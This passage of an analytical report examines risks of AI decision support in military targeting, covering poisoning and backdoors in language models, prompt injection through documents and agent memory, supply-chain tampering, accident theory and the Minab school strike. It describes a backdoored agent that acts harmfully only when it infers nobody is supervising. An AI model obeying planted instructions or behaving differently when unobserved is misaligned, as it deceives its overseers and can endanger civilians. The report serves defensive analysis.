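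These rates count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries, which suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A commander who asks a question once faces a lower risk. The 92.7 percent could reflect a success rate as low as about 8 percent on a single try, and the 10.5 percent a rate as low as about 0.35 percent. Attack success rose with model size. With the ordinary-text trigger, it went from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one. They also planted only a fixed command, which is simpler than changing a model's judgment.

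Later training on clean data sometimes deactivates a backdoor, as it did in one experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) with a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on when and how the attacker plants it, so a force can't count on later training to remove it.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any poisoned documents into a particular developer's training data, not producing enough of them. That is a fair point about text from the public web, which developers filter, but the filter would have to be almost perfect if a few hundred documents are enough.

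Decoys may give an opponent an easier way to corrupt a force's training imagery than breaking into its network. If analysts record a struck decoy as a destroyed launcher, and developers later retrain the detector on confirmed strikes, the training data will include a plywood decoy labeled as a real launcher.

The most thorough study of how to find backdoors is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods. Investigators can look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is quick but much less effective on large models. They can also search for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, which worked better but took far more computing. Reese and colleagues call these traditional methods obsolete for large language models,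 where a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker, such as recognising trucks by the dusty roads around them. An enemy who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it as if it were a planted trigger. Investigators who find one may be unable to tell whether the model was sabotaged or badly trained.

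### Instructions planted in text

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise 300 reports, some from public websites, and one page contains an instruction to AI systems not to mention a certain bridge. If the model follows it, the officer gets a fluent summary that leaves out the bridge, with no sign that anything is missing.

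People outside the military already plant instructions for AI models in documents. *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that 17 research manuscripts contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. The people who planted them didn't need access to the models and only had to guess that somebody would use one to review the manuscript.

The danger increases when software keeps notes from earlier tasks or retrieves records from a library. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which a false record in an agent's memory misled the agent on later tasks, so one planted item could affect many answers. An Army official raised a similar concern about software agents that defend military networks, telling DefenseScoop that vulnerable agents would give adversaries more to attack (*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026).

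To defend against poisoned agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before it runs, limiting what the agent may do, and asking a person to confirm risky steps. These precautions also help against planted instructions, because a monitor can block an agent's attempt to download unknown software. They help less with decision support, where the harmful output may be text rather than an action, such as a paragraph that leaves out a bridge. Links to the original reports would let a reviewer catch an invented claim but not an omission. Staffs could have the model summarise vetted reports and outside material separately, so that a sentence on a public website can't change the summary of their own intelligence.

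### Suppliers and communications

Most armed forces buy their models from companies that use public datasets, other people's software and rented computers. Reese and colleagues think it impractical for any one organisation to vet all of these. For example, an adversary who gains control of a server hosting part of a public dataset could change the data while developers continue to trust it.

Security researchers at Wiz found weaknesses in AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private material. They reported SAP's flaws to the company, but an attacker with the same access might have altered a model before its owner downloaded it. Insiders can do damage without breaking in. According to a Chinese news report that Reese and colleagues cite, an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of its models.

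An enemy may find it easier to cut a system off than to corrupt it. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A decision support tool that loses its data link may keep running on old information and still show yesterday's positions on the map. This is more dangerous than a blank screen unless the display shows how old each item is.

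Dependence on one supplier creates a similar weakness even without an enemy. Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security" after the dispute over guardrails. Yet Maven still relied on the company's model, Claude, during a large exercise in Morocco, according to military and industry sources in CBS News's *AI warfare is here* (2026). The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude, not evidence of tampering. But operators would lose the same functions whether a contract dispute or a cyberattack removed the model overnight.

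### What has worked outside the laboratory?

Many of the most alarming attacks have worked only under favourable conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated them mostly in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy would rarely have either. A printed pattern that fools a model from ten metres in good light may do nothing from a drone at 3,000 metres in haze.

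| Point of attack | Shown in the field | Shown mainly or only in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Decoys, camouflage and false ship positions | Patterns designed to make a particular model mislabel an object |
| Training data | Spammers gradually shifting what Gmail's filter accepts | Hidden triggers in image and language models |
| Text | Concealed instructions to AI reviewers | False records in an agent's memory |
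| Supply and communications | Shared model files carrying ordinary malicious code; disabled satellite modems | Altered models that behave normally until triggered |

None of the field cases is a confirmed attack on a military AI decision support system. Reese and colleagues looked for hidden triggers in models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This gives some reassurance, but only weak reassurance about large language models, because the detection methods they used work badly on those models.

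DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to test how well military AI withstands attack. It will build a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The programme's page describes the operational risks as "largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in a DARPA announcement that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine several kinds of attack to do real harm.

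The design addresses both of the sceptics' points. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. It must also consider several sensors at once, including cameras and laser ranging on a ground vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras on a drone. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises. These documents describe plans rather than results. The targets are autonomous vehicles and aircraft, so the findings should apply to the image models inside decision support systems, but much less to software that ranks plans.

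Combining sensors makes deception harder. Webcams exposed the false ship positions in 2021, and a thermal camera may show that a wooden launcher has no warm engine. The benefit depends on how the system combines the evidence. Suppose a decoy has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of two independent sensors, and camouflage has a 20 percent chance of hiding a real launcher from each. If the system reports a launcher only when both sensors detect one, it will accept 4 percent of decoys and miss 36 percent of real launchers. If one detection is enough, it will accept 36 percent of decoys and miss 4 percent of real launchers.

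| Rule for marking a target | Decoys marked as launchers | Real launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 4% | 36% |
| Either sensor is enough | 36% | 4% |

A force that requires both sensors to agree wastes few missiles on decoys, but it lets the enemy hide a launcher by defeating either sensor. The figures also depend on the sensors failing independently, but a decoy with a heater inside may fool both.

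The sceptics are probably right that altered images and backdoors are beyond most enemies for now, and that a competent force should worry about decoys first. Enemies also learn more easily from decoys. When a missile hits a wooden launcher, the side that built it knows immediately that the deception worked, whereas someone who planted documents on a website may never find out whether a model read them. But an enemy without access to the target system can still practise on commercial models that resemble it, and may capture equipment during a long war.

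### When staff suspect a compromise

Suppose analysts discover that a system has labelled three enemy launchers as buses and that someone may have tampered with the model. They then have to doubt its other labels. If the fault were an ordinary one, they could repeat the test under the same conditions and work out where the model fails. But if someone planted a backdoor, the model fails only when a particular trigger is present, and the analysts don't know what that trigger is.

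Passing the usual tests is therefore little evidence that a model has no backdoor. If staff think there is a 10 percent chance of a backdoor and the model passes, the chance is still about 10 percent, because a backdoored model would have passed as well. If they then use a scanner that finds 80 percent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. Watching the system at work may also fail to reveal a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which a backdoored agent carried out its harmful action only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it.

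Even when investigators find a backdoor, nobody yet has a reliable way to remove it without damaging the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. The model's earlier outputs are also in doubt, and staff may already have copied its labels into target lists and its summaries into briefings.

A commander who suspects a system has been compromised can keep using it, since it may still be right nearly all the time, or switch it off and lose its speed in the middle of a battle. CSET's brief warns that discovering a compromise could leave leaders unsure whether critical capabilities still work, which in a crisis might tempt them to strike first. An enemy might achieve part of this effect just by claiming to have poisoned a model. If the claim included one convincing detail, the staff would have to investigate it and could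 not fully disprove it.

The best preparation is to make a suspect system easier to isolate. In the memo discussed earlier, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend a secure data centre for running and fine-tuning military models, and automated tools to find and repair tampering. A force could also keep an older version of each model and a record of which outputs went into which decisions. If the newer version came under suspicion, staff could withdraw the targets that depended on it and keep those analysts had confirmed from other sources.

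## Why do errors spread in fast, closely linked operations?

On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement office a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of Central Intelligence, told Congress in July that planners had used a flawed method to locate the office. None of the databases they used to check the target listed the embassy's current address, so every review missed the mistake.

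The error got through because the reviews relied on records with the same gap. This happened even though nobody had tampered with the databases and the planners weren't handling hundreds of targets a day. Software that connects the steps of the targeting cycle can make more steps depend on one record and leave less time between steps.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The best-known theory of such failures comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that some accidents happen because several small faults, each harmless alone, combine in a way nobody foresaw, and not because of a single bad part or careless operator. Systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling are especially prone to this.

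Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of work. For example, a leaking pipe might short-circuit the alarm for an unrelated pump. Designers can't test every possible interaction because the number grows quickly as parts are added. Four tools form six pairs, and twenty form 190. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts (Perrow, quoted in the essay *When accidents are normal*), so a fault in one reaches the other before anyone can intervene.

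A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because the effects of a burst are easy to predict. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a mistake in the timetable. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such a system "normal" because they follow from the way it is built, not because they happen often. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work in health care, he thought a major accident in such a system becomes more likely over time, whatever safety measures its managers take.

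Safety measures can cause accidents, because each new alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow's publisher gives the example of Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

### One false record in a targeting cycle

Suppose an intelligence database lists a building as a munitions store, although a clinic moved in two years ago. A detection tool that uses the database labels a van outside as a military supply vehicle. The ranking tool puts the building near the top of the target list because munitions stores are important targets. Another tool recommends a bomb large enough to destroy stored ammunition, and its damage estimate assumes that few civilians are inside. The military lawyer then receives a file whose parts all agree because they rely on the same outdated entry.

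The van's label is an example of interactive complexity because an analyst may treat it as fresh evidence that the building is military, without knowing that the label came partly from the building's own record. How tightly the steps are coupled depends on how results pass between them. If each tool sends its result straight to the next, the file may reach the lawyer within minutes, whereas requiring an analyst to request a new photograph before the building goes on the list gives someone a chance to notice the clinic. Investigators of the Minab school strike also had to consider an out-of-date database.

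The Pentagon is bringing its data together in a new War Data Platform, which Cameron Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to Congress describes as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. This can reduce errors. Analysts used to move between eight disconnected screens, and people make mistakes when they copy information from one to another. A correction to a shared record can also reach everyone at once. But a false record spreads just as quickly, and merging databases may remove the only conflicting record that would have alerted anyone to the error.

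### What five checks are worth

Suppose each case goes through five checks, each of which is right 98 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five are right in about 90 percent of cases (0.98⁵). Out of 1,000 cases, about 96 contain at least one mistake, but in nearly all of those the faulty check's result differs from the others, so somebody can investigate. All five are wrong together in only about three cases in a billion.

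Now suppose each check is still right 98 percent of the time, but half of its mistakes come from false records that all five checks use.

| Source of the mistakes | All five checks right | All five checks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | About 3 in a billion |
| Half from shared false records | 94% | 1 in 100 |

Fewer cases now contain a mistake, because the mistakes fall on the same cases. But in ten of every 1,000 cases, the false record makes all five checks wrong, and no disagreement alerts anyone. Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, because each still scores 98 percent.

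A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the town might be more useful than the other five checks together, while a sixth check that used the same record would add nothing. If the photograph or call exposed 80 percent of the false records, it would reduce the ten undetected cases to two.

### How long does each target get?

Manson (2026) reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that the United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers can spend longer than that on each target because staffs work in parallel. If twenty reviewers are on duty at all hours and each target needs only one of them, they have about 29 minutes per target.

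Targets prepared before the war loosen this limit further. If staff had prepared 900 of the 1,000 in advance and spent only ten minutes rechecking each, the same twenty reviewers would have more than three hours for each of the remaining 100. But a file that someone checked carefully six months ago may now be wrong because the building's occupants have changed.

Reviewers also have less time per target in busy periods than the average suggests. If 300 targets arrived in one hour, the twenty reviewers would have four minutes for each. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI-supported targeting may outpace the people who authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it does depends on staffing, preparation and the busiest hours, and a daily total doesn't show any of these.

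Stanley testified to Congress that the Pentagon's systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that they had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He may have been describing different parts of the process. The difference matters because staff can still find a false record if data moves between tools in seconds but a strike takes hours to arrange, but not if the whole process takes seconds.

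Faster decisions aren't always better, even by the standards of John Boyd, whose decision loop officers often cite to justify speed. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, points out that Boyd put orientation, or making sense of a situation, at the center of the loop. Deciding sooner doesn't help a staff that has misunderstood the situation, for example by misidentifying a building it plans to bomb.

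### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. The Patriot's computer followed programmed rules rather than patterns learned from data, but its crews had very little time to check the threats it identified, as users of machine-learning systems may too.

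The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. Patriot computers classify objects partly by their flight path, and the Patriot battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, covered models from all over the world. The Tornado's descent matched these criteria, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at their radar. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

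The battery sent an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry concluded that the missing code made the accident more likely. But the two codes may not have been independent checks, since a loss of power could have prevented the aircraft from answering on either.

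The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown the object was a friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but did not focus on spotting false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

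American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. This fits Perrow's theory well. A working IFF reply would have prevented the launch, and narrower criteria or a short delay might have too. But delay was also dangerous, because a crew that waited for certainty about a real missile might have been killed by it.

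The Navy pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a Patriot system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The order and the automatic setting were each reasonable on their own, but together they caused a launch that nobody had intended.

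### Can well-run organisations prevent such accidents?

A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where a mistake could kill many people but seldom did. They called these "high reliability organisations". The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summarised their belief that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

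In such organisations, leaders put safety first, crews train constantly, and several people watch for the same danger. Junior staff can act without waiting for permission. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Staff report small mistakes, and managers use the reports to improve procedures.

Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled place contradictory demands on the people who run them. Tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so people need to follow central procedures exactly. But they also need freedom to improvise, because the procedures for a complex system don't cover every combination of faults. The Patriot crew followed their procedures and killed two allies. More freedom would have helped them only if they had also had more information.

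In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had strong reasons to prevent accidents and no American weapon had ever detonated by mistake. The high-reliability researchers' theory implied that the archives would show few close calls and organisations that learned from them, while Perrow's implied many close calls, including some caused by safeguards.

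Sagan found many such failures, including false warnings of attack. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland with an early-warning radar. The bomber had been watching the radar so that, if commanders lost contact with the base, its crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. This safeguard created a new way for the system to fail, because if the bomber had crashed into the base, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup together, which could have looked like an attack.

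Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. His evidence can't fully settle the matter, because a close call can also be read as proof that the last safeguard worked. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, also objected that his group had described how some organisations stayed safe and had never claimed that all could. But Sagan did show that decades without a disaster can owe a great deal to luck.

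Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that findings about high-reliability organizations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. Part of their success therefore comes from loosening the coupling rather than managing it well.

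Targeting staffs also have fewer chances to learn than a carrier's crew. Sailors repeat the same tasks every day with equipment that changes slowly, and they usually see the result of a mistake at once. A targeting staff may never find out that a strike hit the wrong building, and its software may change often. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Staff who have just learned where one model fails would soon have to learn where another does.

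### The flash crash of 2010

A well-documented case of automated systems interacting badly comes from financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program's rule was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

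High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If reselling among themselves then raised the volume to 20,000 a minute, the program would sell 1,800, even with no new long-term buyers.

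The program finished in about 20 minutes. According to the official investigation, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using both human traders and several programs. At one point the price fell by about 3 percent in four minutes.

The 2010 flash crash did not require a malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of individual trades and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Investigators at the time did not blame manipulation (Drum, 2010). But in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over false orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing. An adversary can therefore contribute to such an accident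 without being its only cause.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, which helped to stop the fall. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause didn't protect many individual shares, which were entering a separate crisis. Regulators and exchanges then agreed on a trial rule to halt any S&P 500 share for five minutes if it moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*.

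The comparison with war fails here because two opposing armies have no common authority that can stop them both. A stock exchange can stop every buyer and seller at once, and a regulator can impose the same rule on all exchanges. If one army pauses its systems, the other may use the time to attack, and neither can easily tell whether the other has really paused. Military strikes also cannot be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards.

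The comparison works better within a single force. A commander can order every headquarters to pause, and software could trigger the pause automatically if, for example, the number of recommended targets suddenly tripled. Such a rule would catch a surge in errors but not one false record on an otherwise ordinary day.

### Do planning agents remove pauses or add checks?

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises rigorous testing and says commanders will make every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials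 want to speed up tasks that now require manual coordination between teams.

Much of that coordination is tedious, and armed forces would be right to cut some of it. But when an analyst calls another team about the supposed munitions store, someone there may mention seeing patients at the door. If an agent fetches the team's file instead, the analyst doesn't need to call, and the commander may never hear about the patients.

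Agents could also give staff more time to check. Thunderforge, another Pentagon project, provides planning agents to American commands in Europe and the Pacific. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Breaking Defense item about an independent test in which planning teams finished their analysis of a mission 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of other teams. The item promotes a publication by Scale AI, a Thunderforge contractor, and doesn't name the testers. If the result holds, a ten-hour analysis would take about six and a half hours, leaving planners three and a half to question their assumptions. Agents can also reportedly build a simulation in hours instead of weeks, so staff could test several plans.

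Some companies build the checking into the agents. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* reports one company's claim that its agents compare sources with one another and mark what is uncertain. Comparing sources could reveal the clinic if one of them were a recent photograph. But three agents that run on the same language model and read the same database may all repeat the same mistake.

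The number of agents makes all this harder to supervise. By May 2026 the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had deployed more than 60,000 of them, according to Stanley, though most probably do office work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If one agent uses another's summary as a source, an error can spread between them in a way that nobody planned.

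The Pentagon's current incentives favour removing pauses. In its January strategy, it argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, officials must measure how quickly they deploy AI, how long operations take, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not how many errors are caught. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

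Speed has real military value, since a mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes. But a building that has been in a database for ten years will usually still be there tomorrow. Developers could program the same agents to report a launcher to the commander at once, but to hold a report on the building until an analyst has examined a new photograph.

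## How did the three sources of risk combine in the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and American target records apparently still listed it that way.

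The US government has confirmed almost none of this. The Pentagon says only that it is investigating. President Trump said "I don't think it was us", though he later acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame. The only official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

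Most other details come from unnamed officials or from what reporters and researchers have inferred from satellite images and missile fragments. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times and based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

### From naval base to school

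The site's history is known mainly from satellite images. In 2013 the school building and the base formed one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An outer wall still enclosed both the school and the base, so an analyst who knew the old layout could easily have mistaken them for a single site.

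Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the main military intelligence database, which staffs use to develop targets. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school (the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*).

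The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. Each review may have made the entry look more reliable, even though none added a recent photograph.

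### The days before the strike

After negotiations with Iran collapsed, American planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the list because it can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Officials say staff loaded the Minab record into Maven along with many others, and that the site became a recommended target for the first day. Work on the lists, which once took hours, took several minutes. Analysts, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high at every stage.

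Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, known as target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

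No one from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the site either, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine. The team at Central Command (Centcom) had been cut from ten people to one, and Hegseth had reduced the teams across the department by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. The officials blamed the lack of a review on these cuts and on a separate decision to leave the teams out of planning.

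Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and school staff phoned parents to collect their children. Missiles struck Minab at around 10:45, according to the provincial governor. Officials cited by Bloomberg say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify the number. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. This identification is a strong inference, and it agrees with the preliminary findings that officials described to The New York Times (2026) in March.

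### How many people died?

Iranian state media reported in March that the strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 people in all (CNN, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said it killed at least 175 (The Independent, *Old intelligence and AI*, 2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months checking names and put the death toll between 157 and 168. It identified 123 children and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff and five parents.

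Iranian state media have since given a figure close to Airwars's. In November, Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) relayed a toll of 168 people, including 123 children. The earlier count of 168 children was therefore probably the total death toll, misreported as the number of children. The count of 123 children is the best supported because Airwars has a name for each of them.

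### Who or what was to blame?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, March 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. In their view, people had missed the changes in satellite images and failed to record public information about the school, which could be found even by scanning Iranian business listings. They thought AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because it can take in far more information.

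However, nobody has reported that the AI tools already in use gave any reason to doubt what the building was. Albergotti describes a common practice in which reviewers ask for a computer comparison of old and new images only after noticing something odd themselves. That may explain why no doubt was reported, since a reviewer looking at an old image would have seen nothing odd.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later, with knowledge of the inquiry, described a larger role for the software. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. This would be automation bias, though it is unclear why the staff expected Maven to make these checks. The officials didn't claim that Maven had misidentified the school, and they listed over-reliance alongside the old data, the rush and the staff cuts.

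Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool's purpose differently from how the contract defines it. Palantir and the officials could therefore both be right, because Maven may have worked as the contract required while staff relied on it for something else.

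After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, such a check was technically possible, though it might not have flagged this school.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the Defense Department is responsible because it used "a deeply flawed decision-making process", whether or not AI was part of it. The Pentagon had published a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but under Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof also thinks AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely, which makes it more important for an institution to design the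 process well.

Her argument explains the missing checks better than it explains the error in the building's entry. The building had been a school for years by 2019, and its entry stayed uncorrected even while the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff was at its largest. That staff may never have looked at Minab, because no strike there was imminent. But a fuller commitment to civilian protection would still have had to include correcting old records.

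Other targeting experts want better-connected databases and more automation. According to The Decoder, one proposal is to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Linking the databases might also have delivered the 2019 note to the people who needed it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. Automated checks will also need skilled people to resolve the conflicts they find.

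### Would it have happened without each source of risk?

The technology contributed to the strike most clearly through the incorrect entry for the site. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the target list if they had identified it as a school, so a correct entry would almost certainly have prevented the strike. But the same error could have misled a staff that used no AI.

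Whether the strike would have happened without Maven is much less certain. Albergotti's sources thought the site was probably a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list the military had built over decades, so planners might have struck it anyway. The Decoder relays a different account, in which the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the software moved Minab up the ranking, or if staff working by hand would have prepared only the 300 most important targets, the school might not have been hit that day without Maven. No public evidence shows where the site would have ranked.

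Among the users' decisions, bypassing the warnings probably mattered most. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target's record with a recent image, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or two ten-hour shifts for 25 analysts. Centcom may not have had 25 qualified analysts to spare, but it could have postponed strikes on the targets with the oldest records. A current image of the playground would have given an analyst good reason to stop the strike.

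The role of over-reliance on Maven is harder to assess. Even staff with no trust in the software would have had little time and a record that gave no sign of uncertainty. Trust in Maven changed the outcome only if staff who trusted it less would have looked for newer evidence.

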